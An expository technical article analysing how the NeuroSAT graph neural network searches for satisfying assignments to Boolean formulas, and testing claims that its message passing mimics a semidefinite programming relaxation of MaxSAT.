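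"Almost all" means that an objective drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception. But the coefficients of a formula are simple fractions, so a particular formula could still be an exception. Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2018), in *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs*, remove the exceptions, but only for larger $p$. Cifuentes and Moitra (2019), in *Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method*, instead perturb the objective and the constraints slightly, and show that the method then reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time with $p$ only a little above the Barvinok–Pataki bound. Below that bound, the best set of vectors can fall short of the SDP optimum.

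For a fixed number of dimensions, these guarantees stop applying once a formula has too many variables. With $p=16$ dimensions, the 2016 condition holds for up to 134 variables. A formula with 200 variables would need 20 dimensions.

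## How does NeuroSAT reach its verdict?

Belief propagation and semidefinite programming both end by assigning every variable a truth value. NeuroSAT was trained only to predict whether each formula is satisfiable, which a network might learn to do without searching for a satisfying assignment. We need evidence that NeuroSAT does search for one before comparing it with either algorithm.

### Two updates and a vote

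NeuroSAT (Selsam, Lamm et al., 2018, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*) runs on the literal-clause graph and keeps a 128-dimensional embedding for each literal and each clause. All literals start with one learned vector and all clauses with another, so any later difference between two literals, such as $x_1$ and $\neg x_7$, has to come from the graph.

For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, let the matrix $L$ hold the $2n$ literal embeddings as rows, and let $C$ hold the $m$ clause embeddings. The matrix $M$ has a 1 wherever a literal appears in a clause and a 0 elsewhere. One message-passing round then consists of two updates:

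$$C^{(t+1)},\,C_h^{(t+1)}\leftarrow \mathbf C_u\big(C_h^{(t)},\ M^{\top}\mathbf L_{\text{msg}}(L^{(t)})\big)$$

$$L^{(t+1)},\,L_h^{(t+1)}\leftarrow \mathbf L_u\big(L_h^{(t)},\ \text{Flip}(L^{(t)}),\ M\,\mathbf C_{\text{msg}}(C^{(t+1)})\big)$$

$\mathbf L_{\text{msg}}$ and $\mathbf C_{\text{msg}}$ are small feed-forward networks that turn an embedding into a message. Multiplying by $M^\top$ sums the messages each clause receives from its literals, and multiplying by $M$ sums the messages each literal receives from its clauses. $\mathbf C_u$ and $\mathbf L_u$ are LSTMs, recurrent units with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to let in. The LSTMs also carry a second set of vectors, $C_h$ and $L_h$, from round to round.

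Flip swaps the row of each literal with the row of its negation, so the update for $x_2$ also uses the current embedding of $\neg x_2$. This supplies the connection between the two that the literal-clause graph lacks. In the three-clause example from the first section, $\neg x_2$ appears in no clause, so its embedding receives information about the formula only through Flip.

After the last round, another small network turns each literal's embedding into a single number, its vote. NeuroSAT outputs the average of the votes, which means "satisfiable" if positive and "unsatisfiable" if negative. The farther the average is from zero, the more confident the verdict. Because the same functions apply to every literal, the verdict doesn't change if we rename the variables or swap a variable with its negation throughout the formula.

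Much of this machinery is unnecessary. Hůla and colleagues removed the two message networks, so that nodes send their states directly, and replaced the voting network with a linear layer. They also dropped a normalisation step inside the LSTMs and cut the embeddings from 128 dimensions to 16. The smaller network reached the same accuracy, and its simplicity makes it easier to look for an algorithm in it. Apart from sums and Flip, the two LSTMs do all the remaining computation.

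### Training pairs that differ in one literal

With an arbitrary collection of formulas, a network could do well by counting. Formulas with more clauses per variable are more often unsatisfiable, for example, and so are formulas with shorter clauses. Selsam and colleagues designed the generator SR($n$) to make such counts useless. It works as follows:

1. Draw a clause length at random, with a mean a little over 4, then draw that many different variables and negate each with probability 1/2.
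2. Add the clause to the formula and ask a conventional solver whether the formula is still satisfiable.
3. Repeat until a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, and save this formula.
4. Negate one literal in the last clause, and save the result as the satisfiable partner.

The partner always has a solution. The formula had at least one solution before the last clause was added. That clause ruled out every earlier solution, so each one makes all of the clause's literals false. Negating any one of these literals therefore makes the clause true under those solutions.

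The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses and the same clause lengths. Their literal counts differ slightly, since one literal appears once less often and its negation once more, but this is a very weak cue to satisfiability in an SR(40) formula, which has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM that read the clauses without using the graph, and it couldn't exceed 50% accuracy even on its training set.

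The assignments that satisfied the formula before the last clause was added still satisfy all the other clauses, so the best assignment for the unsatisfiable formula leaves exactly one clause unsatisfied. In MaxSAT terms, the network has to distinguish formulas whose best assignment leaves no clauses unsatisfied from formulas whose best assignment leaves one.

### What the votes look like

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running it for 26 rounds on each. On SR(40), it classified 85% of formulas correctly, including 96% of unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of satisfiable ones. Since half of the test formulas are satisfiable, a verdict of "satisfiable" is correct about 95% of the time and a verdict of "unsatisfiable" only about 78% of the time.

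On one satisfiable formula with 20 variables, nearly all literals had slightly negative votes for several rounds. A few scattered votes turned positive, but too few to change the average. Then, within a round or two, all the votes became strongly positive, and after that the network's state hardly changed. Selsam and colleagues saw the same pattern on every satisfiable formula that the network classified correctly. On the other formulas, the votes stayed slightly negative for as long as the network ran. NeuroSAT never became highly confident that a formula was unsatisfiable.

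A search would behave like this because, until it finds a solution, it looks much the same whether or not one exists. There is no obvious reason why a classifier that added up evidence for and against satisfiability would do the same.

### Reading a solution from the embeddings

The votes don't reliably contain the solution. In the 20-variable example, most variables had one literal with a clearly higher vote than the other, and these differences happened to give a satisfying assignment. On other formulas they didn't, because the voting network compresses 128 numbers into one and may lose the distinction.

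The full embeddings are more informative than the votes. Selsam and colleagues projected them onto two dimensions and coloured each literal by its value in the solution the network eventually reached. The colours were mixed until the jump in the votes, when the literals separated into two groups, one for true and one for false.

To extract an assignment, they ran k-means, a standard method that looks for a given number of clusters, and obtained two cluster centres $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. A variable goes into the first group if

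$$\|x_i-\Delta_1\|^2+\|\neg x_i-\Delta_2\|^2<\|x_i-\Delta_2\|^2+\|\neg x_i-\Delta_1\|^2$$

where $x_i$ and $\neg x_i$ stand for the embeddings of the two literals. The variable goes into the second group otherwise. The rule uses both literals at once, so it can't give a variable and its negation the same value. It doesn't tell us which group is true, so one tries both possibilities and checks them against the formula.

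This yielded a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas in SR(40), only three percentage points below the share that the network correctly called satisfiable. Luck can't explain this, because there are about a trillion assignments to 40 variables and the method tries two. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that random assignments to satisfiable SR(40) formulas leave about 22 clauses unsatisfied on average. The clustering step can't be solving the formulas either, since k-means receives only the embeddings and not the clauses.

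Hůla and colleagues found that the clusters also fall in roughly the same places for different formulas. They averaged the embeddings of all true literals across many solved formulas, then did the same for false literals. The embeddings of individual true literals lay close to the average for true literals and far from the average for false ones, and the reverse held for false literals. So the network seems to have a fixed internal code for "true", although its training data didn't include truth values for literals.

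### Do the clusters account for the verdict?

The clusters might be a by-product that the verdict doesn't depend on. To test this, Hůla and colleagues removed the voting layer and classified formulas by how well their literals separated. They divided the literals into two clusters with k-means and computed the silhouette score. For a single point, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Hůla and colleagues used the training set to choose a threshold and called a formula satisfiable if its score was above it. This classified 85% of the test formulas correctly, the same as the network with its vote.

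Cluster separation therefore predicts satisfiability about as well as the vote does. The equal totals don't prove that the vote measures separation, since the two methods could misclassify different formulas. The silhouette score also doesn't depend on which assignment the clusters encode, so two tight clusters get a high score even if that assignment leaves several clauses unsatisfied.

A stricter test is to call a formula satisfiable only if the clusters give an assignment that satisfies it. Mojžíšek and colleagues reported the accuracy of this test for several networks that they trained on SAT/UNSAT labels alone. For the network closest to NeuroSAT, which uses a literal-clause graph and LSTMs, the trained output was right on 83.9% of SR(40) formulas and the cluster-based verdict on 79.6%. For two networks with one node per variable instead of one per literal, the corresponding figures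 were 80% and 78.3% for one, and 81.9% and 76.1% for the other.

The difference must come from the satisfiable formulas, because the cluster-based verdict is never wrong on an unsatisfiable one, where no assignment can pass the check. In the network closest to NeuroSAT, clustering solved 59.2% of the satisfiable formulas, and averaging this with 100% on the unsatisfiable ones gives the overall accuracy of 79.6%. To reach 83.9%, the trained output must have recognised at least 67.8% of the satisfiable formulas, even if it made no mistakes on the unsatisfiable ones. So for at least 8.6% of satisfiable formulas, the network gave the right answer although clustering recovered no solution.

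One possible explanation is that the network found a solution that k-means misread. Another is that it came close to a solution, with most literals in two clear groups, and this may be enough for the network to vote satisfiable. The numbers fit this second explanation reasonably well. The assignments from clustering left an average of 1.27 clauses unsatisfied over all satisfiable formulas, or about three for each formula that clustering failed to solve. A third possibility is that the vote also depends on some statistical cue unrelated to any assignment. Separating these explanations would require comparing the vote, the separation and the recovered assignment for each formula, which can't be done from totals.

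In some networks, the cluster-based verdict may be at least as accurate as the vote. Hůla and colleagues extracted solutions for 80% of satisfiable SR(40) formulas from a single run of 100 rounds. A verdict based on checking those solutions would be 90% accurate, compared with 85% for their network's vote, though the two figures aren't directly comparable if the vote used fewer rounds.

The original NeuroSAT also classified about 4% of unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable. Those formulas have no solutions, so the vote is not a strict check of an assignment. It seems to depend on something that usually accompanies finding a solution, and the best candidate so far is the separation of the literals.

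### How the gap falls over rounds

If the network searches for a solution, its intermediate states should improve over the rounds. Mojžíšek and colleagues turned the embeddings after each round into an assignment and counted the unsatisfied clauses. That number dropped steeply in the first few rounds and then more slowly, which is typical of iterative optimisation. It fell steadily on most individual formulas but fluctuated on some, particularly unsatisfiable ones, and occasionally the last assignment was worse than an earlier one.

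These curves come from a close relative of NeuroSAT with one node per variable and a simpler recurrent unit than an LSTM. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained it to output good assignments, which makes the falling gap less surprising. But their networks trained only on SAT/UNSAT labels also ended up with low gaps. On unsatisfiable SR(40) formulas, assignments from the clusters in the network closest to NeuroSAT left 2.62 clauses unsatisfied on average, compared with about 21 for random assignments and a best possible value of 1. Training on SAT/UNSAT labels doesn't directly reward nearly satisfying assignments to unsatisfiable formulas, so this is better evidence that the network is solving something like MaxSAT.

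Mojžíšek and colleagues go further and describe the rounds as gradient steps on a hidden objective. The curves alone don't establish that, because many procedures, including local search, reduce the gap quickly at first and slowly later. Comparing the embeddings with the semidefinite objective is a more specific test, which the next section covers.

### More rounds on larger formulas

NeuroSAT can continue its search past the number of rounds used in training, as a search that repeats the same step should. Selsam and colleagues ran it on SR(200), whose formulas have five times as many variables as the largest training formulas. It solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in the usual number of rounds and 25% in four times as many. They also encoded small graph problems as SAT formulas, such as colouring a graph or finding a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. These formulas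 look different from the training formulas and had over two and a half times as many clauses as those in SR(40). NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones after 512 rounds. A network that relied on statistical quirks of its training set would be unlikely to do this.

Extra rounds help only up to a point, however. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained one copy of their assignment network on formulas with up to 40 variables and another on formulas with up to 100. They gave both at most 100 rounds and measured the share of satisfiable formulas that each solved:

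| Test formulas | Trained on SR(40) | Trained on SR(100) |
|---|---|---|
| SR(40) | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| SR(100) | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| SR(200) | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| SR(400) | 3.0% | 36.5% |

Both copies had the same architecture and the same limit on rounds, so the difference on SR(400) comes from the weights. Training on larger formulas apparently produced an update rule that works better at large sizes. (Oddly, the second copy did better on SR(200) than on SR(100), and I would not read much into the exact figures.) The networks seem to have learned something partly tuned to the formula sizes they saw in training, which makes it harder to say that NeuroSAT has learned one general algorithm.

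More recent experiments support both findings. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained NeuroSAT to produce assignments for random formulas with up to 256 variables. They found that larger formulas need more rounds at test time. At these sizes, two rounds per variable worked about as well as a fixed 512 rounds, and both did much better than a fixed 32. At 1,024 variables, performance declined even with the extra rounds. NeuroSAT solved 84.5% of the formulas known to be satisfiable with three literals per clause and at most 256 variables, while the best classical method, a local search, solved 99.98%. For very large formulas, Skenderi and colleagues estimate that NeuroSAT stops finding solutions at about 3.8 clauses per variable, compared with 4.2 for local search and for survey propagation with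 decimation.

### What "unsatisfiable" means

The evidence suggests a simple decision process. The network moves the literals towards an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If the literals settle into two clear groups, the votes turn positive and the verdict is "satisfiable". If that hasn't happened by the last round, the verdict is "unsatisfiable" by default.

On this account, "unsatisfiable" means only that the network didn't find a solution in the time it had. Some of these failures depend only on the starting vectors. Hůla and colleagues gave the literals random starting vectors instead of a single shared one, and ran the same trained network several times on each formula. One run solved 3,990 of 5,000 satisfiable SR(40) formulas, and 32 runs with different starting vectors solved 4,457, so the single run missed at least 467 formulas that the network could solve. On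 larger formulas, failure to find a solution is even weaker evidence that none exists. The assignment network trained on SR(40) solved 3% of satisfiable SR(400) formulas, so on a balanced test set, only about 51% of the formulas it failed to solve would be unsatisfiable.

The same architecture can learn to decide in other ways. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions of three to nine clauses. It classified the test set perfectly, and its votes became strongly negative on unsatisfiable formulas. The literals involved in the contradiction ended up in their own cluster 98% of the time. Selsam and colleagues think it probably memorised the three patterns, and they found no sign of a general method for proving unsatisfiability. They also trained the architecture to predict, for each literal,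 whether some solution makes it true. That network made sensible predictions within a few rounds and showed no sudden jump. So NeuroSAT's search comes from training on SR($n$) with a yes/no label, and we shouldn't expect it in every network with this design.

Training on SR($n$) would plausibly favour searching for solutions over searching for proofs. A solution is easy to check by message passing, because each clause can be checked using only the values of its own literals. A proof that no solution exists has to rule out every assignment, and a typical SR(40) formula has no small subset of clauses that is contradictory by itself.

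Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue that the obstacle is more general. Complete solvers change the formula as they search. They try a value for a variable, delete the clauses it satisfies, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Modern ones also add clauses that record the cause of the contradiction. A network like NeuroSAT applies the same update to the same graph in every round. Chen and Yang conclude that it can't simulate a procedure that changes the graph, and that it more closely resembles an incomplete solver.

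The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has a gap. A network could keep the graph fixed and mark a clause as deleted in its embedding, so that the clause sends no further messages. Chen and Yang similarly set the embeddings of unsatisfied clauses to zero when they show how a graph network could imitate local search. Adding clauses is harder to imitate, because the graph has no nodes for them. Chen and Yang call their claim a conjecture and write that the paper "does not claim GNN is provably unable to achieve UNSAT".

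Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) prove a related limit in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*. They start from a small formula with three conditions, $x_1=x_3$, $x_1\neq x_2$ and $x_2\neq x_3$, each written as two clauses. The formula is satisfiable, but changing the last condition to $x_2=x_3$ makes it unsatisfiable. In both formulas, every clause has two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. NeuroSAT starts all literals with the same vector, so they receive the same messages in every round and their embeddings stay identical. No clusters can form, and both formulas get the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them.

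Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that similar pairs exist even for much more powerful networks that keep embeddings for groups of nodes instead of single nodes. For any group size, such a network fails to distinguish some satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one, even with at most three literals per clause. So no such network can recognise every unsatisfiable formula without also rejecting some satisfiable ones. Random starting vectors, like those Hůla and colleagues used, break the symmetry and so avoid this obstacle, but failing to find a satisfying assignment still doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

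The limit probably explains few of NeuroSAT's errors on random formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, required all literals that message passing can't distinguish to have the same value, and used a solver to check whether a solution remained. For random formulas with three literals per clause, three rounds of message passing almost always distinguished enough literals for a solution to remain. Of 448 formulas from SAT competitions, many of them with regular, repetitive structure, only 234 still had a solution, however many rounds were run. If SR(40) formulas resemble the random ones in this respect, then NeuroSAT's architecture allows it to find most of the solutions it misses, but the procedure it learned fails to find them.

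## Does the network climb the semidefinite objective?

NeuroSAT seems to move its literals towards an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, but many procedures would do that. Hůla and colleagues suggest a specific one, in which the embeddings behave like the vectors in a semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation of MaxSAT and each message-passing round increases the relaxation's objective.

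For the formula with the clauses $x_1\lor x_2$, $\neg x_1$ and $\neg x_2$, the best assignments satisfy two clauses, while the relaxation reaches 2.125 by placing the truth vector and the two variables' vectors at 120 degrees to each other. If a network runs an SDP solver, the objective should rise over the rounds and end close to 2.125, with the vectors spread out. It should also end at about the same value from any starting vectors, because the relaxation is convex. A network that finds a good assignment in some other way could also raise the objective, but there would be no reason to expect it to exceed 2.

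### The objective over the rounds

Hůla and colleagues tested their account on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause, for which the relaxation is easy to write down. After each round $t$, they did the following:

1. Take the embeddings of the positive literals $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The negative literals stay out because the relaxation assumes that the vector for $\neg x_i$ is $-\mathbf y_i$.
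2. Add an estimate of the truth vector $\mathbf y_0$, which has no node in NeuroSAT's graph.
3. Shift the vectors so that their mean is zero, and rescale each one to length 1.
4. Compute the matrix of inner products, $Y^{(t)}=L^{(t)}L^{(t)\top}$, where the rows of $L^{(t)}$ are the rescaled vectors, and evaluate the objective $\operatorname{Tr}(WY^{(t)})$.

The paper describes the second step in two ways. The main text defines the truth vector as the average embedding of true literals across many solved formulas, but the supplement defines it as the average embedding of the literals that are true in the solution extracted from the current formula.

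For comparison, they ran an SDP solver on each formula. In the examples they plotted, the objective computed from the embeddings rose over the rounds and levelled off below the solver's value.

The test could have failed. NeuroSAT's training formulas have clauses with a little over four literals on average, so the network might have found only poor assignments for formulas with two-literal clauses. But the rise tells us little about how the network finds good ones. Suppose the embeddings of the true variables gather tightly around a point $T$ and those of the false variables around a point $F$, and let $q$ be the fraction of variables that are true. The mean is then $\bar m=qT+(1-q)F$, and subtracting it gives

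$$T-\bar m=(1-q)(T-F),\qquad F-\bar m=-q(T-F)$$

After rescaling, these are opposite unit vectors, wherever $T$ and $F$ were originally, and the estimated truth vector equals the first. Every inner product is therefore 1 or $-1$, and the objective equals the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. Since NeuroSAT's literals do form two clusters on formulas it solves, the final height of the curve mostly reflects how good the assignment is.

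The beginning of the curve is equally uninformative. Random vectors in many dimensions have inner products near zero, so each two-literal clause contributes about 3/4 to the objective, which is also the fraction of such clauses that a random assignment satisfies on average. The curve therefore starts near the score of a random assignment and ends at the score of the network's final assignment.

Any procedure that gradually separates the literals into a good assignment would produce a similar rise. We can score an ordinary true/false assignment on the same objective by placing each variable's vector at $\mathbf y_0$ or $-\mathbf y_0$, as lecture notes from Princeton University explain for the maximum cut problem. A greedy local search that flips a variable only if this increases the number of satisfied clauses uses no vectors, yet its score would never fall and would level off at or below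 the relaxed optimum.

The supplement estimates the truth vector from the network's own answer, which makes a rise in the objective even more likely. A literal that moves towards its final position therefore also moves towards this vector if it ends up true, and away from it if it ends up false. This tends to raise the objective as long as the final assignment is better than a random one.

### The gap below the solver's value

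We should expect any network that settles on an assignment to fall short of the relaxed optimum. When all the vectors lie along one line, the objective can't exceed the number of clauses the best assignment satisfies, and the relaxed optimum is often higher. In the three-clause example, a network that found an optimal assignment would still be about 6% below the relaxed optimum.

Hůla and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from a poor estimate of the truth vector. They took the inner-product matrix after 40 rounds and optimised it further with a gradient-based SDP solver, which closed the gap for most formulas. When they plotted how much each inner product changed for one formula, those with the truth vector had changed the most, which they took as support for their explanation.

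The closed gap is weak evidence about the network, because a solver should be able to close it from almost any starting point. *The non-convex Burer-Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* rules out inferior local optima for almost all objectives if the vectors have enough dimensions, and it also shows that a solver can then escape from every saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to improvement). *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* (O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) constructs exceptions, which are maximum cut problems that have inferior local optima even when the vectors have $n/2$ dimensions. But these problems had to be specially designed, and there is no particular reason to expect random formulas to have such optima.

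A more informative test would count the steps the solver needs from the network's last state and compare them with the steps it needs from random vectors and from a good local-search assignment whose vectors have been moved slightly off the line through $\mathbf y_0$. Without that nudge, the solver would never leave the assignment, because the gradient has no component perpendicular to the line when all the vectors lie on it. If the network's state were no better a starting point than a nudged assignment of the same quality, the closing of the gap would not support the SDP account.

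The plot of changes is potentially stronger evidence. If the variables' inner products with each other hardly needed to change, then the network had already arranged the variables almost as the relaxation would, and only the truth vector was in the wrong place. One can check this without a solver. With the variables' vectors held fixed, and two literals in every clause, the best truth vector is

$$\mathbf y_0=\frac{\sum_i (n_i^+-n_i^-)\,\mathbf y_i}{\big\|\sum_i (n_i^+-n_i^-)\,\mathbf y_i\big\|}$$

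where $n_i^+$ and $n_i^-$ are the numbers of clauses that contain $x_i$ and $\neg x_i$. Recomputing the objective with this vector would show how much of each gap was due to the estimate. Hůla and colleagues didn't do this, and their plot of changes covers only one formula, so we don't know how typical it is.

Some of the gaps were negative after the extra optimisation, which means the optimisation reached a higher value than the reference solver had when starting from random vectors. No set of vectors can exceed the true optimum, so the reference solver must have stopped below it on those formulas. The original gaps for those formulas were therefore slightly larger than measured.

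The objective value of the network's vectors would be useful to know even if the network isn't an SDP solver. Goemans and Williamson's rounding argument works for any unit vectors, optimal or not, so rounding the network's vectors with a random plane would satisfy, on average, at least 0.878 times as many clauses as their objective value. A high objective measured on a particular formula would therefore guarantee that rounding does well on that formula on average.

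### What the curves should be compared with

Hůla and colleagues report no curves for untrained networks. One could run NeuroSAT with random weights, cluster its final embeddings, estimate a truth vector from the clusters and plot the objective in the same way. Any rise in the objective would then come from the architecture or the measurement procedure. This baseline matters because randomly initialised language models passed a test for an algorithm in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

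Curves from other solvers are also missing. One could compare the network with a local search and with an actual SDP solver, such as the method in *Low-rank semidefinite programming for the MAX2SAT problem* (2018), which is based on the Mixing method and reaches the global optimum if the vectors have enough dimensions. The middle rounds, before the clusters form, would be more informative than the final ones, because both solvers and the network may end with similar assignments. If the network's inner products in those middle rounds were closer to the SDP solver's than to the local search's, that would favour the SDP account specifically.

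The negative literals offer another check. In the relaxation, the vectors for $x_i$ and $\neg x_i$ are opposite at every step. NeuroSAT keeps a separate embedding for each, and the original version starts both from the same vector. One could measure how soon the two embeddings become opposite and whether this happens before the network settles on an assignment. The published test can't show this because it uses only the positive literals.

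### A shared direction for "true"

The truth vector in the relaxation is a common reference for all variables, so Hůla and colleagues looked for a counterpart in NeuroSAT. They found one in the average vectors for true and false literals described in the previous section. Different formulas share these averages, so one can read a literal's value from the nearer average instead of clustering each formula's literals and trying both ways of labelling the clusters.

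However, almost any algorithm would need such a fixed code for truth values, because the same update functions run on every formula. A clause's update function can detect that the clause already contains a true literal only if "true" is encoded in much the same way in the incoming messages for every formula. A network that estimated marginals, as belief propagation does, would also need a consistent way to represent them.

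The semidefinite relaxation doesn't require "true" to point in the same direction for every formula. Rotating the truth vector and all the variables' vectors together leaves their inner products, and therefore the objective, unchanged. An SDP solver that starts from random vectors will usually end with "true" pointing in a different direction each time, unless its designer fixes the truth vector in advance. The shared direction is compatible with an SDP solver whose truth vector is fixed, but it doesn't favour SDP over the alternatives.

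### The loss for longer clauses

The objective for two-literal clauses doesn't cover formulas from SR($n$), where most clauses are longer. Hůla and colleagues therefore wrote down a loss for clauses of any length and trained a network to minimise it, in place of the usual SAT/UNSAT labels:

$$\sum_{c}\ \prod_{l\in c}\frac{1-s_l\,\langle\mathbf y_l,\mathbf y_0\rangle}{2}$$

The sum runs over clauses and the product over the literals in each clause. The vector $\mathbf y_l$ belongs to the literal's variable, and $s_l$ is $-1$ if the literal is negated and 1 otherwise. They kept a random truth vector fixed. Each variable also started with a random unit vector, which the network updated every round and then rescaled to length 1. To get an assignment, they set a variable to true if its inner product with the truth vector was positive, and they called the formula satisfiable only if this assignment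 satisfied it.

The trained network was right on about 73% of formulas, compared with about 85% for NeuroSAT trained on labels. Gradient descent directly on the vectors, with the same loss but no network, was right on about 65%.

The difference in solving ability is larger than the difference in accuracy. All the errors are on satisfiable formulas, so if these made up half of the test set, as is usual for SR(40), the network's 73% accuracy means it solved only about 46% of the satisfiable formulas, and direct optimisation's 65% means it solved about 30%. Hůla and colleagues' label-trained network solved 80% with a single start.

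They present the experiment as further support for the connection to SDP, and they call the loss an SDP objective. It isn't one. The loss contains the variables' vectors only through their inner products with the truth vector. Let $a_i=\langle\mathbf y_i,\mathbf y_0\rangle$ and $p_i=(1+a_i)/2$, so that $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor for the literal $x_i$ is then $1-p_i$, and the factor for $\neg x_i$ is $p_i$. The clause $x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3$, for example, contributes

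$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,p_3$$

This is the probability that all three literals are false if we independently set each variable to true with probability $p_i$. The loss sums this probability over all clauses, so it equals the expected number of unsatisfied clauses under independent random rounding. It depends on only one number per variable, regardless of the vectors' dimension.

Other researchers had already used this objective without vectors. *FourierSAT* (Kyrillidis, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2019) turns each clause into a polynomial whose variables range from $-1$ to 1, and proves that the sum of these polynomials gives the expected number of satisfied clauses under the same independent rounding. *FourierCSP* (2025) extends the approach to variables with more than two possible values.

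To see what the loss leaves out, we can split each variable's vector into a part along the truth vector and a part $\mathbf u_i$ perpendicular to it, so that $\mathbf y_i=a_i\mathbf y_0+\mathbf u_i$. The SDP value of the clause $x_i\lor x_j$ becomes

$$\frac{3+a_i+a_j-\langle\mathbf y_i,\mathbf y_j\rangle}{4}=\underbrace{\frac{3+a_i+a_j-a_ia_j}{4}}_{\text{independent rounding}}-\ \frac{\langle\mathbf u_i,\mathbf u_j\rangle}{4}$$

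The first term on the right is the probability that independent rounding satisfies the clause. The last term appears only in the SDP and lets the two variables depend on each other. For the formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$, the SDP reaches its optimum of 2 whenever the two vectors are opposite. If they are also perpendicular to the truth vector, independent rounding sets each variable by a fair coin flip and satisfies only 1.5 clauses on average.

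The last term also affects whether an optimiser gets stuck. For example, a formula can force $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be equal by including $\neg x_i\lor x_j$ and $x_i\lor\neg x_j$ for each of the three pairs. If it also includes $x_1\lor x_2$, setting all three variables to true satisfies all seven clauses. Setting them all to false satisfies six, and flipping any one of them from there reduces this to five or four.

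Suppose all three vectors start near $-\mathbf y_0$, which stands for false, and turn together towards $\mathbf y_0$, with the same inner product $a$ throughout. Under independent rounding, the expected number of satisfied clauses is

$$5.25+0.5a+1.25a^2$$

This equals 6 at $a=-1$, falls to 5.2 at $a=-0.2$, then rises to 7 at $a=1$. Moving the variables separately doesn't help either, so gradient steps that start near the all-false assignment go back to it. In the SDP, the three vectors stay identical as they turn, so the six clauses that make them equal keep their full value of 6. The value of $x_1\lor x_2$ is $(1+a)/2$, so the SDP objective rises steadily from 6 to 7 as $a$ goes from $-1$ to $1$.

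The loss is non-convex and can trap an optimiser in a bad assignment. Its minimum is also hard to find, because finding it solves MaxSAT exactly. The loss is linear in each $p_i$ separately, so we can always move that variable to 0 or 1 without making the loss worse, and the minimum therefore occurs at an ordinary assignment. Kyrillidis and colleagues prove that every point where their polynomial's gradient is zero is a saddle point, and that every local minimum within the allowed range gives an assignment with the same value. But that assignment may be as poor as the all-false one above. This loss is exact but non-convex, whereas an SDP relaxation gives up exactness for a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

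The experiment shows that a network that has learned to reduce the loss does better than plain gradient descent on it, presumably because the network has adapted to this kind of formula. Mojžíšek and colleagues later showed that a variant of the loss, $-\sum_c\log V_c$, makes a good training signal, where $V_c$ is the probability that independent rounding satisfies clause $c$. Trained on this loss, their network closest to NeuroSAT solved 62% of satisfiable SR(40) formulas, compared with 59.2% when trained on labels. The average number of unsatisfied clauses over all the formulas also fell from 1.96 to 0.81. They mention training on a convex SDP loss as a separate option, but say that such losses become harder to formulate as clauses get longer.

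None of this shows which objective a label-trained NeuroSAT improves. If anything, the low score of direct optimisation suggests that the network doesn't just take gradient steps on the independent-rounding loss, although a better step size or more restarts might have raised that score. A fair comparison with SDP on SR(40) would need a proper relaxation for longer clauses. *The Mixing method* includes a version for MaxSAT, which found better solutions than linear programming in all the paper's tests.

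### Different starts, different solutions

An SDP solver often starts from random vectors, and Hůla and colleagues compare restarting one to running NeuroSAT from several random starts. The different starts often produced different solutions, and extra starts solved more formulas:

| Satisfiable formulas | Average variables | Solved with 1 start | Solved with 32 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR(40) | 40 | 80% | 89.1% |
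| Latin squares, 8×8 | 133.5 | 56.5% | 98.5% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 196.9 | 47.5% | 96% |
| Logical circuits | 131.1 | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 245.6 | 17.5% | 47% |

The Latin square task is to complete a partly filled grid so that each number appears once in every row and column. The circuit formulas encode inequalities between small arithmetic expressions. The network ran for 100 rounds on SR(40) and 1,000 rounds on the other problems.

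Restarts improve NeuroSAT effectively and take little compute, but the results fit the SDP account poorly, because an SDP solver with enough dimensions should reach the same objective value from nearly every start. In their 2025 paper, Mojžíšek and colleagues therefore revise the comparison. They still describe the network as performing a continuous optimisation similar to SDP, but say its implicit objective is non-convex, because the network can get stuck in local optima or reach different solutions from different starts.

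Reaching different solutions wouldn't be enough to show this, because a convex problem can have many optimal points, and the one the solver reaches may depend on where it starts. In the formula that requires exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be true, any two opposite vectors are optimal. After rounding, some starts will lead to "$x_1$ true, $x_2$ false" and others to the reverse, and both are correct.

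Getting stuck is better evidence, and it is clear in the Latin squares and Sudoku puzzles, which Hůla and colleagues generated to have exactly one solution each. Since no other assignment is equally good, when one start solves a puzzle and another doesn't, the second run has either stopped at a worse assignment or failed to settle within 1,000 rounds.

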